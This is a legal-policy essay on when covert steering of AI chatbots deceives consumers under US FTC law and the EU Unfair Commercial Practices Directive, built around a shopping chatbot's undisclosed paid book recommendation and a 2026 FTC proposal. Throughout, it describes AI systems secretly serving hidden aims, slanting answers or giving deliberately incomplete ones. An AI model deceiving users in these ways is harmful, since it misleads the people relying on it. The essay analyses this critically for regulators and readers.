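# What a Reasonable User Must Understand Before AI Influence Stops Counting as Deceptive

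## The legal test for deception and what an AI user might need to know

Consumer protection law in the United States and the European Union forbids businesses from deceiving consumers. The American rules grew out of cases about mouthwash, used cars and encyclopedias, and the main European ones date from 2005. The same rules cover companies that offer AI systems to consumers, but they are awkward to apply to steering. Steering means designing or instructing an AI system so that its output moves users toward a belief or choice, and a company can do this without the system producing a false sentence. In that case, whether the company deceives its users depends on what they understand about the system, and people disagree about how much they have to understand.

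For example, a woman asks a shopping chatbot for a readable history of the French Revolution for her father. The chatbot recommends one book, with two accurate lines about the author and the style and a link to buy it. The book may well be good, but the chatbot recommended it because its publisher had paid the chatbot's operator to favour it, and nothing on the screen mentions the payment.

### The American test

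The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which does not define "deceptive". The Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), from which two commissioners dissented, summarizes the decided cases in three elements. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

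Because the standard is whether a practice is likely to mislead, the FTC need not find anyone it actually fooled, but it must identify the message the practice conveyed. The words of an express claim establish its message. An implied claim is one that consumers reasonably take from a presentation that does not state it outright. To determine what was implied, the FTC reads the whole document and considers which phrases appear next to each other, the kind of claim and the kind of transaction. For example, a Listerine label placed "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC held that the maker, by putting the two together, implied that the mouthwash could prevent and cure colds. If reading the material does not settle the meaning, the FTC wants outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or a copy test, which is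 a controlled survey of what message people take from an advertisement or interface.

The FTC looks at the net impression, the overall message a consumer takes from the whole presentation, rather than the literal truth of each part. A federal court described the method as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". In a case about the painkiller Anacin, the advertisements hardly used the word "established", but the FTC still found that they left the public thinking the product had been proved superior. For a chatbot, the whole presentation would presumably include the product's name, the marketing that brought the user to it, the user's question and the manner of the reply.

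Omissions are harder to judge. The FTC treats an omission as misleading when the seller leaves out qualifying information needed to keep a claim or a buyer's reasonable expectation from being misleading. Sellers do not have to disclose everything that might be useful, as the agency had said when it rejected a proposed rule on nutrition disclosures. The FTC reached different conclusions in two cases from the 1970s. In *Peacock Buick*, a dealer sold late-model used cars at close to list price without disclosing how they had been used. The FTC was willing to infer from the setting and the price that some buyers would assume the cars had seen no hard use. In *Leonard Porter*, the agency's lawyers argued that unmarked goods sold in Alaska led buyers to believe that Alaskan natives had made them by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint because nobody had shown that buyers of Alaskan crafts assumed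 this.

A seller is not liable for every misunderstanding. The standard example, from a 1963 decision, is the customer who believes that all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark. A baker elsewhere may still use the name, because only an insignificant and unrepresentative part of the public would take it that way. This limit protects sellers from little more than foolish readings, since a reading can be reasonable even if most people don't share it. When a message has several reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate. The FTC also presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it.

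Who counts as reasonable depends on the audience. If a seller targets children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how the practice would affect a reasonable member of that group. It observes that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The same rule can help a seller, because the agency judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Whether another group counts as a special audience depends on the facts of the case.

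Companies often try to correct a misleading message by adding a true one. The FTC is sceptical of this, mostly because people do not read everything, and some only glance at the headline. In *Giant Food*, the hearing examiner found that very few readers of the company's advertisements would take the trouble to read the fine-print disclaimer. Listerine's maker stated that the product did not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them, and the FTC held that such a pro forma statement did not correct the false message. If a seller makes first contact through deception, the practice may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. But some disclosures do work. Fine print may be enough for a qualification of limited relevance, and in a case about a contest the FTC accepted that the body of the advertisement corrected a doubtful headline, because nobody could enter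 without reading it.

The materiality requirement limits the FTC to deception that matters to consumers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because it assumes businesses advertise what they think will interest customers. It also presumes that an implied claim is material if there is evidence that the seller intended it, and that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the information to evaluate the product. Information about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics usually qualifies too. In other cases, the agency may ask for proof, such as a reliable survey or evidence that people pay more for a product with the advertised feature. It does not ask whether buyers have good reasons for their preferences. If they would have chosen differently without the deception, the practice is material and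 has injured them, because the FTC treats materiality and injury as the same concept.

### The European Directive

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers much of the same ground with a more elaborate set of rules. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances (thirty-one in the original text). Practices outside the annex are unfair if they are misleading or aggressive. A general clause also prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

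The legal standard is the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". National courts and authorities use their own judgement to work out this consumer's typical reaction, since the test is expressly not a statistical one. A European judge can therefore decide what the average consumer expects of a chatbot without commissioning a survey. This makes a case cheaper to bring, but it also leaves a good deal to the judge's own sense of what people know about chatbots. In *AI and Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Terryn and Martos Marquez also report the complaint that courts have modelled this consumer without the cognitive biases of real shoppers. They think this complaint is more urgent now that AI makes those biases much easier to exploit.

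Under Article 6 of the European Union's Directive, a trader can mislead even with true information if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer about one of the listed subjects, which include the motives for the commercial practice. Article 7 prohibits traders from omitting or obscuring material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and requires them to identify the commercial intent of a practice "if not already apparent from the context". Courts make allowances for media with limited space or time, but a chatbot's operator will rarely have this excuse because a chatbot has ample room for a disclosure. Under both articles, the practice must also be likely to cause the consumer to make a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made, a requirement that serves roughly the same purpose as materiality in American law.

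A practice can be aggressive without creating a false belief. Aggressive practices involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, and undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. One factor is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. In the United States, such conduct, if it were unlawful at all, would fall under unfairness, which is a separate ground of liability from deception. Recommending the book falls far short of this. It might come closer if the operator knew from earlier conversations that the father was dying and had the chatbot press the daughter to buy before it was too late.

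The clause on vulnerable groups applies even when the trader was addressing everybody. Courts assess a practice from the perspective of the average member of a clearly identifiable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour, its members are especially vulnerable to the practice because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. On paper this is broader than the American rule for targeted audiences, but the difference is probably small because the FTC also takes a group's perspective when a practice primarily affects that group. The list of causes of vulnerability looks dated. Terryn and Martos Marquez call it not particularly helpful in a digital setting and point out that the European Commission's guidance already treats vulnerability as changing with a person's situation.

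The most important European provision for the paid book may be an entry in the annex. The original list banned undisclosed advertorials, meaning editorial content in the media that a trader has paid for without making this clear. The *Amendments to Directive 2005/29/EC*, which the European Union adopted in 2019, added search results, so it is now always unfair to answer a consumer's online search query without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. "Ranking" means the relative prominence given to products, whatever the technology used, and a related provision on how traders explain their rankings covers any query in the form of "a keyword, phrase or other input". The woman's question is surely an input, and a reply that names a single book gives that book all the prominence. It is less certain whether one title in a conversation counts as "search results".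 If it does, the operator loses in Europe regardless of what the average consumer believed.

The Directive may not last much longer. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would repeal it and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's summary, *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), every trader with an online interface would come under a general ban on designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The vulnerability clause would also extend to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a person's judgement, so a recent bereavement could count alongside age. The Czech journalist Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, describes new rules for software that concludes contracts for consumers, including a duty to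 inform that is supposed to stop shopping agents from becoming "double agents". Those rules would probably not cover a chatbot that only recommends a book, but they would cover one that also places the order. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

### What the user might need to understand

Asking whether a user "understands" a chatbot is too loose for any of these tests, because a person can understand one thing about it and miss another. The woman buying for her father might need to understand any of the following:

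- That she is dealing with a machine. In a shopping chatbot this is probably obvious, though less so if the window shows a first name and a photograph. Telling her is identity disclosure.
- That the machine can be wrong. Terryn and Martos Marquez warn of biased and erroneous advice, which can arise because the data behind a system are outdated or reflect old prejudices. The usual remedy is a reliability warning, a notice that answers may contain mistakes.
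- Whose aims the system serves, and what they are. Here the aims are partly the publisher's, and the publisher wants to sell this title. Purpose disclosure means telling users what the system is trying to get them to believe or do, and for whom. The word "sponsored" goes some way toward that, but it would not tell her whether the money merely broke a tie or pushed out a better book.
- What method it is using. A chatbot can win her over with reasons, with flattery, with talk of dwindling stock, or by never mentioning the rival titles. She could know all about the payment and still not notice any of this.
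- That the influence is tailored to her. Consumers often do not know that a trader has fitted prices or advertising to their supposed preferences, and Terryn and Martos Marquez see in this an enormous potential to exploit people's weak grasp of when someone is persuading them. If the chatbot described the book as consoling because she had once mentioned her father's illness, she would see the description and have no way of knowing why she got it.

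The law of deception covers some of these much better than others. It has long dealt with hidden aims. The FTC found deception in the 1970s when representatives for *Encyclopaedia Britannica* misrepresented why they were contacting customers, and the text of the European Directive mentions both motives and commercial intent. Method and tailoring fit less well, because a deception case needs a false belief, or at least an expectation that turns out to be wrong. Most people probably have some view, right or wrong, about whether they are talking to a machine and whether somebody has paid for what they see. It seems doubtful that many have any view about which persuasive technique a chatbot is using on them, and if they have no expectation about it, a seller's silence cannot make that expectation wrong.

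### The paid book under the 1983 test

Some versions of the case are easy to decide against the operator. If its home page promises "independent" recommendations, or the woman asks whether anyone paid for this one and the chatbot replies that nobody did, that is a false express claim. Its meaning is clear from the words and the FTC presumes that it is material, so the operator has little left to argue. Other versions are easy to decide in the operator's favour. If a line directly above the title states in plain type that the publisher paid for the recommendation, it is hard to see how the woman could still be misled about payment. The same is true of a chatbot on the publisher's own website, where no sensible person would expect to hear about a competitor's books.

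The case as first described has none of these features, so a complaint would have to rest on an implied claim or an omission. The most likely implied claim is that the chatbot recommended the book because it suits her request. This reading has considerable support, since she asked for help choosing and the chatbot answered by naming one title as though it had already made the choice. The operator would respond that this is a shopping chatbot, that shops recommend what they want to sell, and that practically everyone knows this.

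The operator might also argue that a recommendation is only an opinion. The FTC generally does not act against honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limitations. It does act against opinions that are not honestly held or that misrepresent the holder's qualifications or the opinion's basis, and it generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact. Honest belief is a strange thing to look for in software, so it may make more sense to ask whether the system would have picked the same book without the payment. The test of whether an opinion misrepresents its basis fits software much better. If users think a recommendation is based on the book's merits when it is based partly on payment, it misrepresents its basis. But the opinion rule protects the operator if users understand where the advice comes from, so this argument also depends on what users expect.

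The FTC can either presume what users expect, as it was prepared to do with the used cars, or demand evidence, as it did with the Alaskan crafts. For a general-purpose assistant, which people also consult about matters such as homework and health, a presumption that users expect impartial advice seems defensible. For an assistant inside an online bookshop, demanding evidence seems more appropriate, because customers may well assume that the shop promotes some books over others. A free-standing shopping chatbot falls somewhere in between. It is unclear how far the present FTC would rely on presumptions, although Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency, in its 2026 proposal, warned companies that they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with state laws.

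The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority (2022) tested ways to tell shoppers on online marketplaces that sellers had paid for higher places in the search results. A prominent, clear and intuitive disclosure nearly tripled the share of consumers who were aware of the payments, compared with a baseline disclosure. The baseline share therefore can't have been much more than a third, and may have been far lower. If most shoppers miss a payment that the marketplace has disclosed, few chatbot users seem likely to guess at one from a reply that doesn't mention it. This does not quite settle the case of the paid book, because the Danish shoppers were looking at search results, and a person who is unaware of a payment may not have thought about the matter, which is different from believing that the advice is impartial. *Leonard Porter* failed for lack of proof of that kind of belief.

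A copy test could show whether users take the chatbot's paid recommendation as impartial. Researchers would show one group the original conversation and a second group the same conversation with a clear notice of the payment, then ask both an open question about why the chatbot named this book. If many people in the first group answered that the book best matched the request, and far fewer in the second did, the operator could hardly dismiss that reading as the unreasonable mistake of a few people. The recommendation could be deceptive even if many others suspected a payment, because the false reading need only be one of several reasonable ones. The FTC could skip much of this testing if the operator's internal messages showed that it wanted the recommendations to look impartial, because a reading the operator intended is presumed reasonable. Evidence of that intent would also support materiality.

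Without such messages, materiality is harder to establish. The publisher's payment is decent evidence that recommendations sell books, but it does not by itself show that knowing about the payment would be likely to affect a buyer's decision, which the FTC has to establish. The agency need not prove that anyone would have bought something else. Much may depend on whether the product is the book or the chatbot. If it is the book, the woman can evaluate it without knowing about the payment, by reading a sample and some reviews. If it is the chatbot, which is useful to her only because it helps her choose, then a payment that affects its recommendations concerns a central characteristic, and the operator should have known that she would need to be told. The second description seems more natural for a service that people consult to avoid reading all the reviews. A survey could provide evidence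 here too, by asking people whether they would still have followed the recommendation if they had known about the payment. And since the FTC accepts consumers' preferences as they are, it would not matter that the book was as good as its rivals.

The operator might point to a clause in its terms of service stating that it may receive compensation from partners. This is fine print like that in *Giant Food*, and the woman would have had to find it before asking her question. A notice under the text box that AI can make mistakes is easier to see but helps the operator even less, because it is a warning about reliability. It may lead her to check the author's dates, but it gives her no reason to suspect that a publisher paid for the answer.

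The FTC might not pursue this case even if it were a good one. Its policy is to look hard at a case before issuing a complaint when the product is cheap, frequently purchased and easy to evaluate, because it reasons that a seller who depends on repeat customers has little to gain by misleading them. A history book is cheap, and her father can tell whether it bored him. But neither of them can tell from reading it whether the chatbot would have named a better book if the publisher had not paid, so a disappointed customer can't catch the operator and take her business elsewhere.

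## The view that hiding an AI system's aims deceives its users

The case of the paid book depended on what shoppers expect from a chatbot, and there is little direct evidence about that. Some people think the case is simpler, because anyone who asks an AI system a question takes the reply as an attempt to answer it. On this view, if the company has given the system a competing aim without telling the user, she is wrong about what she is reading, and the company has misled her even if every sentence is true. She would need to know whose aims the system serves, at least where they differ from her own, but not how the company trained it or which persuasive techniques it uses.

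The most direct attempt to turn this view into enforcement policy is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, was open for comment until the end of that month, and was still listed as a proposal at the end of August. The statement originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order required the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC missed the March deadline, and according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), some observers assumed that it had quietly dropped the matter. The FTC's examples reflect these origins, but its argument applies more generally.

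### The FTC's argument

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's account of the proposal, describes the FTC's premise that AI companies have represented to the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to achieve what users ask for or would expect, as accurately as technology and resources allow. The evidence is mostly publicity. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists examples, including Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, another law firm's summary, the FTC also bases the implied promise on the nature of the product, because people use a problem-solving tool expecting it to try to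 solve their problem.

The FTC then argues that people rely on the promise. They consult these systems about schoolwork, illness, money and their marriages, and according to a figure the agency cites, they accept more than 90% of answers without checking. So if a company steers its system toward an aim that users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect, users will act on a false belief about what the answer is for. The agency's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its replies to factual questions to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts.

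Under an old rule in deception cases, the company's motive makes no difference. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* reports that the FTC lists profit, a wish to shape public opinion and compliance with state law among possible motives. Because the list includes profit, the theory covers the paid book. The paid book is a better example than the FTC's own because people can see that the chatbot was serving two aims without first settling an argument about history.

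The theory goes further than most of the FTC's previous work on AI. Earlier cases mostly concerned what companies claimed their products could do, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). Under this theory, the FTC would look at what a company designed its system to pursue. Arnold & Porter warn that inquiries could extend beyond the big developers to businesses that adapt someone else's model for their own customers. The bookselling chatbot's operator may well be such a business.

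### What a company would have to disclose

Under the FTC's proposal, a company may give its AI system any lawful aim, even one that competes with the user's, if it tells users clearly enough. In a passage in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC asks the company to make clear, through truthful representations, that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested" or would otherwise expect.

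Under that wording, a notice might tell the woman only that the chatbot gives priority to certain objectives other than hers. She would not know what those objectives were, so she could not tell how much, if at all, to discount the recommendation. A purpose disclosure has to name the aim and whose it is, for example "the publisher paid us to recommend this book". Steptoe seems to read the proposal this way, because its suggested disclosure names the competing objective (in its example, compliance with state law). If the FTC accepted the vaguer notice, companies would probably all adopt it, and users would learn to ignore it.

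How prominent the notice must be depends on how far the system departs from what users expect. The FTC takes this principle from its older cases on headlines and fine print, and the reasoning applies well to AI. A notice has to correct a belief, and some beliefs are harder to correct than others. If a chatbot gives shorter answers at busy times to save on computing, a line on a help page may be enough, because hardly anyone believes otherwise. If it recommends whatever publishers pay for, the notice has to overcome the impression created by the chatbot's name, its advertising and the confident tone of the reply. People may miss a faint warning or interpret it to fit what they already believe.

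The FTC also wants the notice to persist. A disclosure at sign-up may fail if the company's later marketing restores the original impression. This problem is worse for chatbots than it was for mouthwash, because a user may see the notice in January while asking about a recipe and ask about her father's present in June. Repeating the notice with every answer would be tiresome and would probably teach people to ignore it. A sensible compromise would be to show it whenever the competing aim could have affected the answer, which for the paid book means next to the title.

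Two kinds of disappointing answer fall outside the theory. The first is the hallucination, a false output caused by the technology's limits. Companies promise to aim at accuracy but do not guarantee it, so a system designed to answer correctly still does what the company promised when it fails. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a company can still deceive people by understating how often its system makes mistakes. The second kind results from refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect, such as illegal material, and from limits that prevent cyberattacks.

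The FTC exempts these refusals without explaining how they pass the deception test. A decent explanation is that most users probably expect a commercial chatbot to refuse some requests, and a refusal is visible. A person who is refused help breaking into a bank's computers knows that she has not got what she wanted and can look elsewhere, whereas the woman with the paid recommendation does not know that she has anything to look for. This explanation does not cover every safety measure. If a chatbot gives a deliberately incomplete answer to a question about poisons and lets the user believe that it has done its best, she is in much the same position as the woman with the book. Consistency would require a notice there too, even a short one saying that the chatbot has left something out.

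### Whether the companies promised anything

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) is a detailed critique by the man who ran the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to early 2021. Sayyed agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know when a company has designed it to pursue aims materially different from those they reasonably expect. He also supports the rules on motive and disclosure and the exclusion of hallucinations. But he objects that the FTC has skipped the steps that its own 1983 statement requires.

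The first step is to identify the claim, using outside evidence if the advertisement does not make it clear. Sayyed objects that the agency instead took slogans from several companies and inferred from them one promise that binds the whole industry. Much of the material is also puffery, the legal term for boasts so vague or exaggerated that ordinary people do not take them seriously. His examples are "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket." A judge would be very unlikely to treat either as a warranty about training objectives.

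Some of the slogans are less vague than others. A company that calls its system "accurate" can't easily claim that the word meant nothing, at least if the system answers questions about dates and dosages. Sayyed also points to the FTC's concession that AI systems only purport to strive for complete accuracy, which he thinks makes the implied promise harder to infer. The concession arguably helps the FTC, because the promise at issue is about what the company is trying to do. A company that secretly tried to do something else has broken that promise, however good the results were.

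The better reply is that the FTC hardly needs the slogans. Whatever was on the home page, the exchange itself can imply that a recommendation responds to the user's request, and the agency could infer this from the setting, as it was prepared to do with the used cars. But that inference supports only the claim that "this answer is not serving somebody else at your expense". The FTC asserts a much larger claim, that "this is the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Users don't think about chatbots in those terms, and the larger claim would make a company liable for ordinary compromises on cost or speed.

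A smaller claim would also have to vary between products. ACT, a trade association for app developers, asked the FTC to judge expectations by a product's stated purpose, audience and use, and by the company's other statements about it. This looks right, because an assistant on a publisher's own site implies something different from one that its maker advertises as an impartial adviser. A policy that assumed both made the same promise would be wrong about at least one of them.

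Several critics also complain that the FTC has not found anyone doing what it wants to forbid. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, writes that the agency has not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Sayyed traces the central factual claim, that developers secretly train models to distort facts, to one news story about an employee's remarks. The FTC does not need a victim to act, and hidden steering is difficult to document from outside, but the agency can order companies to produce information. Sayyed suggests it use that power to find out what companies promise, what users expect and whether the steering actually happens, which would have been a better start than relying on a news story.

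It matters more here because there was so little case law. In a letter to the agency months before the draft appeared, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) observed that the 1983 statement on deception had distilled settled law. The agency had no comparable line of decisions about AI steering. In TechFreedom's view, it could at most explain how it believes the established principles apply.

### Whether users expect an undivided aim

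Even if companies made the promise, the FTC has to show what users believe. Sayyed's strongest point is that relying on a chatbot's answer is different from having a belief about how the company built the chatbot. People who trust a chatbot enough never to check its answers may still expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone, or they may have no expectation at all.

He is right that the one does not follow from the other. But users may not need a belief about training for a hidden aim to mislead them. Suppose a driver follows her satnav without looking at a map. Her reliance on it doesn't show whether she thinks it favours speed, fuel economy or quiet roads. She then learns that the maker sent her the long way round so that she would pass a client's petrol station. Although she had no view about petrol stations, she believed that the route was chosen to get her home,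 which was false, or at best half true. Similarly, the woman with the book could have believed that the chatbot was answering her question without ever wondering about publishers' payments. This is probably the strongest form of the view, because it relies on an ordinary belief about what an answer is rather than a doubtful belief about machine learning.

In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment that eight other organizations also signed, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law argues that the FTC is wrong to assume that consumers trust AI, citing surveys in which many Americans distrust it. The surveys weaken the FTC's rhetoric more than its theory, because people can distrust AI in one respect and not another. A person who knows that chatbots make things up may check the author's dates but never suspect that a publisher chose the book. The law also protects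 a reasonable minority, so if a fifth of users took the recommendation at face value, the doubts of the rest would not excuse the operator.

A harder problem is that few AI systems have a single aim. The FTC concedes that systems "are likely to simultaneously pursue multiple objectives", and that consumers often expect this. Sayyed replies that the agency must then explain which undisclosed aims defeat consumers' expectations, and he notes that it admits in a footnote that the line may be difficult to draw. The Lawyers' Committee likewise objects that it can find no clear standard for the phrase "unexpected objectives".

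The satnav comparison helps a little. A driver would not feel cheated on learning that her satnav avoids closed roads and military bases, because these aims only limit how it gets her home and she could have guessed them. A detour past a petrol station is different because it partly replaces her interest with somebody else's. Most of the aims that companies build into chatbots, such as politeness, legality and refusing to help with poisonings, are like avoiding closed roads, while an aim that a publisher has paid for is more like the detour.

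Many cases fall in between. A chatbot might steer people away from gambling sites for their own good, or toward shorter conversations because its maker worries about dependence. Nobody else's interest is involved, and some users would be grateful while others would be annoyed. In such cases the FTC would have to find out what users think, perhaps with a copy test, and it should lose if it has not tried.

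Sayyed makes a similar argument about materiality, which the FTC must establish separately. In its 1983 statement, the agency promised to be especially careful with implied claims outside the categories it presumes to be material. A distortion that affects only a few answers on contested topics might not change anyone's choice of chatbot. Sayyed accepts that people may plausibly care whether a system is answering them or advancing an undisclosed agenda. They probably do, but how much must depend on the agenda and the question.

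### Accuracy where there is no right answer

The FTC's title includes the phrase "suppression of accuracy", and many critics think the proposal fails on the word "suppression". *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that there is no accurate default for a company to suppress. A language model that has only learned to predict text reproduces the patterns of its training data, including mistakes and disagreements. Whatever reliability it has comes from later engineering, so developers who adjust it are not moving it away from a natural state of truthfulness.

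The lawyers at ZwillGen also asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. ChatGPT listed Franklin Roosevelt, Einstein and Martin Luther King. Claude and Gemini both listed Roosevelt, King and Henry Ford, but in different orders. None of these lists is wrong, and nobody could say which is best. Yet the FTC's test, as the firm quotes it, depends partly on whether the developer set out to get "a worse output in service of another objective". Sayyed argues that for advice about a marriage, a persuasive essay or a disputed question of history, the best output is not a fact that the agency can find. The Cato Institute accuses the FTC of making itself an arbiter of truth, and compares the proposal with a warning the agency sent to Apple News in February about its selection of stories.

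These objections defeat the "worse output" test, but they are much weaker against the view that hidden aims deceive. Suppose a chatbot gives advice about marriages, and a firm of divorce lawyers has paid its operator to make separation sound a little more attractive. No one can establish whether a particular husband ought to leave, but one can establish that the lawyers paid and that the operator changed the chatbot's instructions, and ask whether he would otherwise have received the same advice. Even if leaving is the right decision, he has a false belief about why he is getting this advice.

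Sayyed recommends that the FTC judge only what it can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources its maker named or avoided certain data, and not whether the system's advice is good. A rule about aims could satisfy him, since a company's instructions, contracts and internal messages can show its aims. It would also resolve most of ZwillGen's examples. The firm asks whether a developer that trains its model not to flatter users has overridden their objectives or prevented an inaccuracy. If the developer did it to give users better answers, it was pursuing the aim it advertised, and the FTC would have no grounds to object even if some users preferred the flattery.

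The same approach makes it easier to defend excluding hallucinations. ZwillGen argues that the rate of false answers is itself a design choice, because a developer decides how readily the system guesses rather than admits that it does not know. This is true, so the phrase "technological limitation" covers some decisions as well as limits. But a developer that sets the threshold where it thinks users will get the most useful answers is still working for them. If it made the system guess confidently because confident systems keep people subscribing, it would be pursuing a competing aim, and the resulting errors would no longer be innocent.

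On this view, the FTC would have difficulty bringing cases about contested facts. If a company trains its model to give what it honestly considers the most accurate account of the causes of the American Civil War, it is aiming at accuracy, even if a commissioner finds the account ideological. To win, the agency would need evidence that the company believed one answer was more accurate and trained the system to give another. Developers rarely write such things down, so very few cases about ideology might succeed. Rather more cases about money could succeed, where contracts exist to serve as evidence.

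### Examples from one side of politics

The FTC illustrates its theory with equity, the correction of historical injustices, the avoidance of unequal outcomes between racial or other groups, and "left-wing ideology", though it could have used something like the publisher's payment. When the FTC (2026) announced the proposal, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". Sayyed calls this choice of examples unprincipled. He argues that, formally, an undisclosed safety rule that makes a request fail diverts the user from what she wanted just as much as an undisclosed commitment to equity that shapes her answer. He also thinks this one-sidedness invites a free-speech challenge.

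The Lawyers' Committee mentions that consumer recommendation systems often favour what is already popular, or produce whatever will keep people on the platform. The FTC might have been expected to put this kind of steering first. A chatbot that prolongs a conversation because its maker earns more from long conversations clearly has a competing aim, and the user is unlikely to notice it.

A regulator's choice of examples does not show that its principle is wrong, and Sayyed offers a version that would apply to everyone. He would make an undisclosed aim actionable, whatever the aim is, only where there is evidence of a specific consumer expectation and the departure from it is material. That rule would cover a developer that slanted its answers to the right or to the left, and even one that changed its models to please the present administration. An executive order of July 2025 bars federal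 agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". If a developer altered its public model to win federal contracts, and in doing so moved the model away from answers the developer believed to be accurate, it would have the kind of undisclosed aim that the FTC describes.

Some who share the FTC's concern think the draft is too narrow. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from FDD, a Washington national security think tank, treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial and legal guidance and for medical decisions. But it criticizes the FTC for focusing on companies that manipulate their own models' outputs or misrepresent their systems while overlooking another significant source of the problem.

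### Correcting bias and obeying state law

Civil rights and consumer groups object most strongly to the idea that reducing bias reduces accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address discrimination in an AI system makes it less accurate. ZwillGen gives the standard counterexample of early facial recognition systems. Developers trained them mostly on white men's faces, and they worked well on white men and badly on everyone else. Better training data made them both fairer and more accurate. The Lawyers' Committee adds that a system that works worse for some people because of their skin colour is not "helpful" or "reliable" to them, whatever its average score.

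When a correction removes errors, the FTC has no case under its own theory, because the company has moved closer to what users wanted. A conflict arises only when a company gives up some predictive accuracy for a different goal. The Lawyers' Committee imagines tenant-screening software that approves white applicants while rejecting similar Black ones, and complains that fixing it would be deceptive under the FTC's theory. If the software was misjudging Black applicants, fixing it deceives nobody. If the vendor instead equalized approval rates by making its predictions of who pays the rent less accurate, and still advertised the best possible predictions, a landlord could fairly complain that he hadn't been told. The vendor could then keep the fix and tell him about it.

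The groups also make a simpler argument that the FTC has not really answered. People expect products to comply with the law, and the Lawyers' Committee finds it bizarre to think they make an exception for AI. A landlord who buys screening software presumably assumes that it follows the laws against housing discrimination. Failing to mention an aim can't mislead users who already take it for granted. The FTC could respond that people who expect lawful software may not know how much a particular law changes the answers. That might be true of an unusual or very demanding law, but it is a weak basis for presuming deception whenever a company follows a state law.

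The FTC claims that its theory can override state laws, and singles out Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The agency fears that developers who can be liable for discrimination by their customers will quietly alter their systems' outputs, and it argues that federal law implicitly displaces state law where the two conflict. But a developer could alter its system to satisfy Colorado and tell its users that it had done so, which by the FTC's own account would remove the deception. Sayyed concludes that there is no conflict, and Steptoe describes disclosure as one way to comply with both laws. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue instead that such laws make hidden distortion more likely, because companies would find it difficult to disclose the changes in full. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) raises the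 constitutional objection that only Congress can override the states in this way, and that it has so far declined to. Sayyed agrees that a non-binding policy statement cannot do so. He would cut the FTC's passage on state law to one sentence, which says that compliance with state law is no defence for a company that deceives its customers.

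## The view that users must be told they are dealing with a machine

To apply the FTC's theory, an investigator has to find out what aims a company gave its system, and companies seldom publish them. On a less ambitious view, a company must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and other laws can cover the rest. The European Union and at least fourteen American states have adopted some version of this view.

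### The case for a label

Supporters argue that a person who mistakes a chatbot for a human being will make other mistakes as a result. She may take "I couldn't put it down" as evidence that somebody has read a book and liked it, as it would be if a bookseller said it. She may also feel awkward about refusing, or assume that the person advising her would get into trouble for lying. Knowing that she is dealing with a machine corrects all of these mistakes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that the European rule is meant to help people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust accordingly.

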